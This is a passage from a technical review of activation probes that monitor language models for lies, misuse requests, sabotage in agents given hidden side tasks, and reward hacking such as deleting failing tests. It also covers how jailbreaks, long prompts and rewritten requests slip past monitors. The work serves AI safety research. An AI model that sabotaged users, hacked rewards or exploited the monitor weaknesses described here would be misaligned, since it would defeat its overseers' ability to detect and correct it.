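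The 0.93 is still optimistic, because a probe trained within a dataset can use cues that exist only there. When the lies are denials of dangerous knowledge, for instance, a probe might succeed by recognising denials. Relying on such cues could also explain the worst transfer result, which was on those denials. Logistic regression scored 0.14 and 0.13 at the two layers of Mistral, and the polynomial scored 0.16 and 0.12. The researchers suggest that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is reversed when it falsely denies hazardous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that a probe trained on confident fabrications learned to flag confident claims. It would then rate an honest "I know how to do this" as more deceptive than a false "I don't".

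Using sparse autoencoder features did not solve the problem in Gemma 2. Logistic regression averaged 0.50 over the four datasets when trained on the model's activations, and 0.48 when trained on the output of a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. More varied training data did not always help either. Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained linear probes on DolusChat's fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, and on the full mixture. The best training set depended on the test dataset and the layer, but it was never the full mixture. Kumar's added styles helped because they varied something irrelevant to lying while keeping the lie the same. Mixing types of lie changes the signal, so a single linear probe has to fit several different signals at once.

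### Targeted probes and ensembles

If a single probe has to be a compromise, designers could use several. Natarajan and colleagues tested this idea with linear probes on Gemma 2 9B. They wrote a pair of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, for each of 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment, forgery and lies told under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. They also trained probes on 34 more general wordings.

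The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, had a mean AUROC of 0.721 over the ten deception datasets, compared with 0.689 for the original wording. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The probe for lies under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on the dataset where models deny facts they know. On sandbagging, AUROC rose from 0.518 to 0.657.

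The 0.797 overstates what a deployed system could achieve, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on the test data. To check how much this mattered, they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% for a random choice among 16. They also generated new datasets for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight, so knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but not reliably.

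In one example, Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answered a question about faulty software. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because honesty went against the role. The targeted probe, trained on instructions about outright lies, correctly did not flag it.

A monitor that runs several linear probes and keeps the highest score is non-linear. In the earlier example with belief b and assertion a, the score b − a detects only the lie in which the model denies what it believes, and a − b detects only the lie in which it affirms what it disbelieves. The maximum of the two scores is 2 for both lies and 0 for both honest answers, so it separates them perfectly. Their average is 0 in every case, and any average of linear probes is itself a linear probe. An ensemble that takes the maximum could therefore cover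 several kinds of lie without requiring one direction that fits them all.

Flagging a reply whenever any probe flags it also produces more false alarms. If 16 probes each wrongly flag 1% of honest replies, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe would need a threshold that only about 0.06% of honest replies exceed, so it would miss more lies. In practice the mistakes overlap. Natarajan and colleagues found that six of their 16 probes gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85, so combining those six would add few false alarms but would also catch few extra lies.

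Moustafa, Feser and Mai instead propose a gate, a separate component that identifies the kind of situation and sends the activations to the appropriate probe. This would avoid adding up every probe's false alarms. But the gate would also have to work on unfamiliar situations, and a mistake could send a lie to a probe that ranks it as honest.

There is some evidence that combining different kinds of monitor helps. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations their probe was least certain about to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination did better than either alone, even when the language model was a small fine-tuned one that did worse than the probe, so the two apparently made different mistakes. That result concerns high-stakes conversations rather than lies. Natarajan and colleagues recommend ensembles of specialised deception probes for future work but did not build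 one. It is not yet known whether such an ensemble would beat a single probe, at the same false-positive rate, on a kind of lie that none of its members had seen in training.

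## Evidence from production systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tested activation probes that detect misuse of their own commercial models. Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's looks for conversations in which a user extracts help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither company's test covers lies or sabotage by the model itself. The results are still relevant because a misalignment monitor in regular use would face similar conditions. Inputs can run to a million tokens, and nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a 1% false-alarm rate is high.

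### The Gemini cyber-misuse test

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 inputs, all short: 1,928 attack requests, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 conversations that gradually turn malicious. The probes read Gemini's activations on the user's input, at the layer halfway through the model.

Four of the nine test sets are harmless. They contain ordinary short prompts, security questions that resemble attacks (such as how a famous breach happened), coding prompts that average over 900,000 tokens, and long security conversations that never become malicious. The other five contain attacks, which include plain short requests, requests buried in huge amounts of code, conversations that escalate, requests wrapped in published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

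The table gives the percentage of mistakes on each set. Unlike the two linear probes, the attention, MultiMax and rolling-means probes pass each activation through the same kind of small MLP before pooling. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a black-box monitor that reads the prompt and follows written instructions for classifying it.

| Test set | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling means | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
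|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short look-alikes | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 4.70 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 7.76 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Look-alike conversations | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 15.31 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
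| Long prompts | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Escalating conversations | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 30.50 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 5.17 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Rewritten requests | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 44.78 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 5.35 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The last row depends on a judgement about which mistakes matter. The published totals can be reproduced as

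(50F + 2L + 5M)/57

where F is the average false-alarm rate on the two ordinary sets, L is the average on the two look-alike sets, and M is the average miss rate on the five attack sets. Ordinary false alarms have the largest weight because attacks are rare in real traffic. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise the same measure on separate validation data. Some of that data was long, so although the probes' weights came from short inputs alone, the thresholds did not.

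Some of the test sets are small. The published percentages imply only 61 look-alike conversations and 231 long attacks. A single look-alike conversation therefore changes the rate for that set by 1.6 points. Kramár and colleagues excluded most of their long attacks because the requests inside them also appeared in the training data.

### Separating pooling from the MLP

The three non-linear probes share the same MLP, so the differences between them mostly reflect pooling. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks because of dilution. The rolling-means probe missed 3%, and its false-alarm rate on harmless long prompts rose only from zero to 1.2%. MultiMax caught almost every long attack but flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts. A 20-head version of MultiMax flagged 82% of those prompts, as expected if each head adds a maximum that rises with prompt length.

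The two linear columns show the effect of pooling without an MLP. Replacing the mean with the largest moving average cut misses from 99% to 2% on long attacks and from 70% to 3% on jailbreaks, while false alarms on ordinary short prompts stayed at about 1%. A weighted sum of each activation was therefore enough to catch nearly all of these attacks. But the same monitor wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and three-quarters of the look-alike conversations.

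The rolling-means probe avoids most of those false alarms, but the MLP may not be the reason. The probe also learns how to weight the tokens within each window, and it uses the same pooling rule in training and afterwards, whereas the moving-average probe trains with a plain mean and switches to a moving average later. Kramár and colleagues don't report results for an MLP probe with mean pooling or a rolling-means probe without the MLP. Their results therefore show a large benefit from pooling but don't measure the benefit of applying a non-linear function to each activation.

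The linear probes may also have been badly tuned. In a separate test on public classification tasks with the open model Gemma 2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while their attention probe reached 0.98. But a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.95 on the same tasks, and using it as the linear baseline removes about four-fifths of the attention probe's apparent advantage. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's weakness to training settings chosen for probes with at least 10 to 100 times more parameters. On TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions and the closest of these tasks to lie detection, the attention probe scored 0.94 and the logistic regression 0.93.

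Better tuning would not make mean pooling work on a million-token prompt, but it might well reduce the false alarms that put the moving-average probe last in the comparison.

Training on long prompts is an alternative to changing the architecture. An attention probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly below every probe trained only on short inputs, and missed 1.34% of long attacks. No whole number of misses out of 231 gives 1.34%, so this probe was probably tested on a different set of long attacks. The practical advantage of rolling means is that they avoid the extra compute needed to train on long prompts.

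Neither approach solved the other shifts. The rolling-means probe still missed 26% of the escalating conversations and 42% of the rewritten requests, and no method was best on every test set. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a suitable architecture. Their results support this, since the new pooling rules brought the clearest improvement on length, the shift they were designed for.

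### Random starts and automated search

For each design, the table gives the weighted error, in per cent, of the typical start among the 100 random starts, the start chosen on validation data, and the start that did best on the test data. A designer could not have identified that last start in advance.

| Probe | Median start | Chosen start | Best start on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
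| Linear, moving average | 8.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| MultiMax | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Rolling means | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The non-linear probes' results mostly vary more between training runs than the mean-pooled linear probe's, but the MLP is not the only cause. The moving-average probe has no MLP and its results still vary widely, probably because taking a maximum exaggerates small differences between runs. The rolling-means probe has both an MLP and a maximum, yet its results are almost as consistent as the mean-pooled linear probe's.

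One of the attention probe's 100 starts had half the error of the start selected on validation data. Comparing a single trained attention or MultiMax probe with a single linear probe could therefore be misleading. The choice of design still mattered more than the choice of start. Selecting a start on validation data lowered the error by an average of 0.8 points across designs, while switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to rolling means lowered the median error by 3.7 points.

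When Kramár and colleagues resampled the 100 starts many times, the rolling-means probe beat both linear probes in every resample. It beat the final AlphaEvolve design in only 51% of resamples, so the two were indistinguishable. Resampling accounts for variation between starts but not for the small size of some test sets, so the comparisons are less certain than they appear.

The AlphaEvolve search started from an attention probe with a weighted error of 3.53% and lowered the error to 2.53%. The final design had the lowest false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts, at 0.1%, but missed 11% of published jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues had expected a larger improvement based on the search's progress curve. They believe that some of the early progress came from lucky random starts rather than better designs. The search also scored its candidates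 partly on long prompts, so the final design's success on long inputs is not purely generalisation from short ones.

### Probes against prompted language models

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error of any single monitor, at 2.04%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%. The rolling-means probe had an error of 2.64%, lower than the 3.71% of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Running the probe with a MultiMax maximum reduced its error to 2.50%. According to the study's text, this variant outperforms all the language models, but in the published table Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower error.

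The ranking also depends on how the errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight of a missed attack from 1 to 5 because the original weight produced thresholds that let too many attacks through. Under the original weights, rolling means scored 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. The ordinary attention probe tied with Pro even though it missed 92% of the long attacks, which is a reason to check the individual error rates before trusting a single total. The comparison also favours the probes in one respect, because their thresholds were tuned to the measure while the language models gave fixed verdicts. None of eight further prompts for the language models reduced both false alarms and misses.

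A probe uses so much less compute than a language model that it can be useful in a cascade even if it performs less well. Kramár and colleagues find the cascade's two cut-offs by starting with every request going to the language model, then gradually reassigning requests to the probe. The probe allows the lowest-scoring requests and flags the highest-scoring ones. At each step, they reassign requests from whichever end of the score range adds less error per language-model call avoided.

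Total error can fall when the probe handles more of the requests, because it is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. With the rolling-means probe and Flash, error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash, although one passage of the study gives 3% for what appears to be the same setting. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone. Combining the probe with Flash also gave a lower error than combining it with Pro at every cost. However, the confidence intervals for most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best setting using the test data, so the advantage over Flash alone may be smaller in practice.

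### Anthropic's linear probe over all layers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe, with no MLP or attention, for a similar purpose. For each token, the probe joins the activations from every layer of Claude into one list and computes a single weighted sum. It runs while Claude is writing, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

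Scoring during generation creates a problem with the labels, because each training conversation has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful conversation usually begins harmlessly. Suppose two conversations open with the same chemistry question and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

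Cunningham and colleagues change the probe's training in two ways. They average its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot cause a conversation to be flagged. They then weight the loss at each position by exp(z), where z is the averaged score there, and scale the weights to add up to 1. Positions with low averaged scores therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss.

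Suppose an exchange has ten positions, nine with z = −3 and one with z = 3. If the exchange is labelled harmful, the plain average loss is 2.75, because the nine low scores all count as mistakes. The weighted loss is only 0.11, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty. If the exchange is labelled harmless, the plain average loss is 0.35 and the weighted loss is 2.98. The weighted loss therefore penalises a single confident false alarm heavily, which is appropriate when one flag ends the conversation.

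When the monitor runs, it replaces the 16-token window with a moving average, which needs only one stored number. The score remains linear in the activations despite the weighted loss and the averaging. But the decision is non-linear across tokens, because the system acts if the average crosses the threshold at *any* point in the reply, which is the same as comparing the largest moving average with the threshold.

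Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Claude. None of these people's conversations were in the training data. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. More attacks succeeded when it used fewer layers, or when either the window or the weighted loss was removed. The probe did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one three times larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than either classifier. The exchanges were no longer than 20,000 tokens, so the test did not cover inputs as long as the million-token ones in the Gemini study.

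Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or averaging the Haiku classifier with the smaller text classifier. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did, which suggests that the probe picks up something the text classifiers miss. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test data, but equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice probably made little difference.

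The complete system is a cascade with one cut-off instead of two. The probe reads everything, and if its score is high enough, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe can let an exchange through on its own, but it cannot refuse one. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. That 0.05% includes any requests that were actually harmful, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%.

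This refusal rate is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its first system, but not below the 0.036% of the same team's previous cascade, which used two text classifiers and no probe. The probe's clear benefit is that it reduces computation. The new system needs about an eighth as much computation as that cascade and a fortieth as much as a single large text classifier reading everything. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's announcement of the system, reports about 1% additional compute.

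Cunningham and colleagues also report that the system with the probe was the most robust they tested, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The results are good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed without making it noticeably less robust.

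### Where non-linearity pays

Both designs average the evidence over short stretches of text and then act on the highest average, which is a non-linear step. Switching to this kind of pooling is the best-supported change for a designer who has a mean-pooled linear probe and long transcripts.

The two studies differ in how they score each token. Kramár and colleagues apply an MLP to one layer, while Cunningham and colleagues apply a weighted sum to all layers. Neither study tests the other's design. The moving-average linear probe that did badly on Gemini resembles Anthropic's at inference, but it read a single layer and was trained without the window or the weighted loss. Cunningham and colleagues found that all three differences matter, so its failure is weak evidence against linear scoring. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not test an MLP over all layers, so one might still outperform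 Anthropic's probe.

The published false-alarm rates cannot settle the question either. Rolling means flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and Anthropic's full system flagged 0.05% of its traffic, but the full system includes a language model's verdict. The tasks also differ, because much legitimate programming work resembles a cyberattack, while few ordinary users ask about anything close to making a nerve agent.

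In a cascade, the language model does most of the non-linear computation. A non-linear probe would still be worth using if it sent even slightly less traffic to the language model at the same miss rate. Neither study compares the escalation rates of a linear and a non-linear probe over the same layers, which would show whether it does.

Google has used the findings in misuse probes for public versions of Gemini. Neither study reports an equivalent result for misaligned behaviour, which would be harder to obtain. Kramár and colleagues had security experts label their short attacks, and Anthropic's attackers supplied thousands of jailbreak attempts whose harm a grader could judge from the text. No comparable dataset exists of lies that a deployed model told without being instructed to. The lesson about pooling probably carries over, since a few sabotaged lines in a long coding session are diluted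 in the same way as a short attack in a long prompt. Anthropic's false-alarm rate probably does not carry over, because weapons questions are rare in ordinary traffic, whereas a lie detector has to assess almost everything a model writes.

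## Tests on agents given hidden side tasks

Natural examples of sabotage are scarce, so researchers instruct models to commit it. *Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, compares linear and non-linear probes on agents that do an ordinary job for a user while secretly following an instruction to do something else. These tests are closer to misalignment than the misuse tests on Gemini and Claude because the agent itself does the harm, but its hidden goal comes only from its system prompt.

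### Training on false statements

FAR.AI's researchers trained the probes on false statements, not on sabotage. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a falsehood. These contextual falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or, in some cases, a well-known fact. For example, the assistant might tell the user that everything worked after a tool reported an error. A reader can label such a statement without knowing what a particular model believes, so the researchers could use the same transcripts for every model.

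About 76% of the transcripts come from older datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "No". The dataset includes all four combinations, so the label depends on how the first answer and the follow-up answer relate, like belief and assertion in the earlier example. A linear probe can succeed on these transcripts only if the model has already computed whether the final answer is true.

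The largest Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, apparently did most of this work. On held-out FIBS transcripts, linear probes on single layers had an average AUROC of 0.925, and MLP probes averaged 0.956. The two span-wise probes, EFC and axial, scored 0.997 and 0.998.

Another 18% of the transcripts contain replies that models wrote in deception games, under pressure to lie, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The remaining 6% cover special cases, such as assistants that misreport earlier tool calls. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on Claude Fable 5's verdicts. The dataset is large but not very realistic, because only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning and almost none of the text came from the models whose activations the probes read.

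### The agents and the labels

SHADE-Arena is a benchmark that pairs ordinary office tasks with harmful side tasks. FAR.AI's researchers ran 14 of its scenarios 25 times each with only the main task and 25 times each with a side task in the system prompt. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to pay back friends after a trip to Cabo, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000, described as resort fees, to a different account. The researchers tested nine models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI.

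The three largest models, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, also worked on 628 programming and system administration tasks from a second benchmark, BashArena. Its four side tasks are to give a restricted user full administrator rights, disable a firewall, download malware, and send passwords to an outside server. Honest work on BashArena can look suspicious because 610 of the tasks require the agent to add a database server to the firewall's list of permitted addresses.

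Each step an agent takes consists of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's result. The researchers used Claude Haiku 5.5 to label whether each step served the side task, giving it one step at a time without the reasoning or the result. They counted the first step Haiku marked as serving the side task, and all later steps in that run, as bad. They counted earlier steps and all steps of honest runs as good. They excluded side-task runs in which Haiku marked no step.

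If the first sabotage comes at step 12 of a 30-step run, steps 12 to 30 all count as bad, even if the agent spends step 20 on the user's task. The label therefore means that the agent has begun to sabotage by that step, which suits a follow-up question about everything it has done so far. When Haiku also saw the agent's reasoning, it agreed with the original labels on an estimated 97.3% of SHADE-Arena steps and 99.85% of BashArena steps.

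The researchers gave each step the contrast score described earlier, which is the probe's score on "No." minus its score on "Yes." after a follow-up question. On SHADE-Arena they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. On BashArena they asked about "a hidden side task", because the more general question caused false alarms in long runs.

The agent's activations may reflect the side task in its system prompt, as they did with the instruction-trained probes described earlier, but a probe that detected only this instruction would do much worse than the probes did. On Qwen3.5-397B, 11,021 good steps come from honest runs and 5,875 from runs with a side task, before the sabotage began. A probe that gave one score to every step of a side-task run and a lower one to every step of an honest run would have an AUROC of 0.83, and it couldn't catch any sabotage without flagging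 35% of the good steps. A probe that also tracked how far the run had progressed could do better, so the calculation rules out only the simplest version of this shortcut.

### Probes against text monitors

With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest text monitors given the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probes' advantage is much larger at a low false-positive rate. The table shows recall at 1% false positives on BashArena, with AUROC in brackets. The monitors in each row scored nearly the same steps. The self-monitor is a second copy of the agent's model that reads the transcript as text.

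| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Self-monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | No usable threshold (0.866) |
| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe and Haiku differ by only 0.004 in AUROC, but the probe catches twice as many bad steps. The Qwen agent also made detection easier for the text monitors by writing phrases such as "side task" or "red team" in text they could see. It did so in 125 to 423 of the 628 runs for each side task, while Kimi K3 did so in only 8 to 24.

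Safety filters hampered the commercial monitors. On SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the Qwen agent's bad steps and 5% of its good ones. The researchers reasonably counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion score, so any threshold that flags anything flags at least 5% of good steps. Opus therefore has a recall of zero at 1% false positives. GPT-6.1 Sol often had the same problem because it gave many good steps the maximum score of 100. These results are weak evidence of how well an unfiltered commercial model would detect sabotage.

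The Kimi K3 monitor is a fairer comparison on SHADE-Arena, where it refused none of the steps it scored. On the Qwen agent, the EFC probe's recall was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the monitor's. But *Telling FIBS* overstates the results when it claims that the probes outperformed every text monitor of this kind. When Kimi K3 was the agent on SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false-positive rate, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the bad steps and the best probe caught 64.5%.

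### What the non-linear probes add

On Kimi K3, the SHADE-Arena AUROC was 0.89 for the linear probes, 0.94 for the MLP probes and 0.98 for both EFC and axial. On the other models, leaving aside the smallest of each family, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other. Recall at 1% false positives varies more:

| SHADE-Arena agent | Linear | MLP | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
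| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |

EFC had the highest recall at four of the five Qwen model sizes, and axial had the highest at the other. The linear probes did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra, so no design was best on every model.

Only the comparison between linear and MLP probes isolates the effect of non-linearity, because both read the same single token at the same six layers. The MLP had higher recall on three of the four agents in the table and lower recall on Ultra. EFC and axial also read the other tokens of the follow-up question and answer, and they combine the layers before scoring. Their lead on Kimi K3 could come from the extra tokens, the combined layers, the non-linear calculation, or all of these. A linear probe on all six layers, averaged over the same tokens, would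 help separate them, but the study does not include one.

Uneven tuning makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers tried four learning rates, and the linear probe's validation loss kept falling as the rate increased, from 0.620 to 0.339 at the highest rate. The MLP's loss was also still falling at the top of the range. Better settings would probably have improved both, as with the linear baseline in the Gemini study. The settings chosen on Qwen also worked poorly for the MLP on Kimi K3, where they gave an AUROC of 0.917 on held-out FIBS transcripts, compared with 0.946 under other settings. The MLP's AUROC of 0.94 on SHADE-Arena may therefore understate how well an MLP can perform.

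The MLP's advantage on Kimi K3 also depended on a large training set. In a separate experiment, increasing the training data from 39,000 to 152,980 transcripts raised the MLP's AUROC by 0.175 and the linear probe's by 0.007. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the MLP trained on 39,000 transcripts scored at most 0.825, probably below the linear probe. One would expect this if a more flexible probe needs more data before it stops fitting accidental details.

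Probes that were better at detecting false statements were not always better at detecting sabotage. On Nemotron-3 Ultra's activations from held-out FIBS transcripts, the linear probes averaged 0.969 and both span-wise probes scored above 0.997. On SHADE-Arena, the same linear probes caught about 50% more bad steps than the span-wise probes.

On Kimi K3, the span-wise probes also depended less on the choice of follow-up question. Their AUROC on BashArena was between 0.97 and 0.99 with each of three questions, while the linear and MLP probes scored between 0.73 and 0.85. On the other two agents, all four probes stayed above 0.80 with every question.

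FAR.AI's researchers recommend a span-wise probe. That is a sensible default for Kimi K3 and the Qwen models, but the Nemotron results are a good reason to also test a linear probe on each new model.

### More data and larger models

For the three largest agents, training on the full set instead of 39,000 transcripts improved AUROC for all 12 combinations of agent and probe, and nine of the gains were clearly larger than chance would explain. Apart from the MLP on Kimi K3, the gains were between 0.0005 and 0.026, and there was no clear sign of performance levelling off.

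Variety among the transcripts mattered less than earlier studies would suggest. FIBS consists of 28 families of transcripts, grouped by topic or format. With the number of transcripts fixed at 39,000, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B by at most 0.005. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one raised it by up to 0.049. Many families share the same follow-up format, so adding another may introduce less variety than the number of families suggests.

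Probes did badly on the smallest models. At a 1% false-positive rate, EFC detected 14% of bad steps on Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 75% on the 27-billion-parameter version. Recall did not rise further with size, and was 73% on Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen3.5-2B also completed only about 6% of its side tasks in the SHADE-Arena runs that the researchers could grade, compared with 53% to 75% for the larger Qwen models.

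All the recall figures above are optimistic because the researchers set each threshold on the same good steps they used to measure false positives. The follow-up questions also fit the scenarios unusually well, especially the one that mentions a hidden side task. A model told to sabotage has an explicit instruction that conflicts with the user's request, whereas a model that came to prefer a different goal during training might not represent its actions as something the user did not ask for. The study's separate tests on hidden beliefs and goals address part of this problem.

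### Detecting parts of misaligned thinking

Giving a probe a more specific target is an alternative to making it more flexible. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (ICML 2026) divides misalignment into 18 indicators, each a small part of the thinking behind behaviours such as strategic deception, sandbagging and self-preservation. Its linear probes are trained on automatically generated conversations to detect these indicators. On benchmarks that differed from the training data and covered five misaligned behaviours, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935, about as good as a strong language-model judge. They rarely flagged ordinary conversations.

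This result is not directly comparable with the SHADE-Arena scores because the tests differ, but it does show that linear probes can be competitive at detecting misalignment when their targets are narrow. Several indicators may each have their own direction in the activations even if no single direction represents misalignment as a whole. A monitor that flags a conversation when any one indicator is high would also be non-linear overall, like the ensembles discussed earlier.

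### Reward hacking

A coding agent hacks its reward when it passes the automated tests without doing the intended work, for instance by deleting a test that its code fails. Reward hacking is the model's own misbehaviour, and researchers can often confirm it from files and test results. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B and asked which behaviour a monitor should learn to recognise.

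If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, the shortcut has not worked, so a dataset of successful exploits would label the attempt as good. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on such labels detected successful exploits with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987, but their AUROCs for all shortcut attempts, including failed ones, were only 0.133 to 0.650. Training on all shortcut attempts, successful or not, raised the latter range to 0.962–0.998. Changing the label definition therefore affected performance far more than changing the probe did in most of the comparisons above.

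Jiang and colleagues also adapted the MultiMax design from the Gemini study. Their version rescales each token's activations, gives each token a linear score, and averages the eight highest scores. In cross-validation it did better than the mean, the last token, an attention probe and a 32-token sliding window. Each reply had at most 600 tokens, so the test does not show how well this method works on long transcripts.

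The paper's best monitor combines MultiMax with two other activation scores and a simple classifier that uses 22 features of the code and tests. It reached an AUROC of 0.997 when comparing attempts at the same problem. But 98.2% of the shortcuts on problems with editable tests involved changing the test file, which a program can detect without activations. The 0.997 is therefore weak evidence that a non-linear probe was necessary.

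The researchers also used their monitors' scores as a penalty in reinforcement learning. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitors remained accurate as the agent changed. This is encouraging because a model trained against a monitor might have learned to evade it instead.

In an earlier study, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used a different kind of label. They fine-tuned one version of each of three models on reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a monitor to tell which version had produced the activations. The monitor converts activations into sparse autoencoder features, applies a logistic regression at each token and layer, and averages the resulting probabilities.

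They then tested the monitor on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets and compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, with F1 ranging from 0.76 to 0.95. The monitor's average score also rose with the proportion of reward-hacking examples in the fine-tuning data. But the labels identify the model version, not what the model did in a particular answer, so the monitor may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling individual attempts by a single model.

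### Turning scores into alarms

In the SHADE-Arena test on Qwen3.5-397B, 22% of the steps are bad. The EFC probe flags 73% of the bad steps and 1% of the others, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. Sabotage would presumably be much rarer in real use, which would lower that share.

Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million steps, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good steps, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. The 16,896 good steps in the Qwen test are too few to establish such a rate, since 0.009% of them is one or two steps.

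False alarms also accumulate over a run. Qwen3.5-397B's honest runs average about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and about 78 on BashArena. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 27% of honest runs on SHADE-Arena and 54% on BashArena would contain at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in particular runs, which would lower these figures. An operator who investigates whole runs should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per step.

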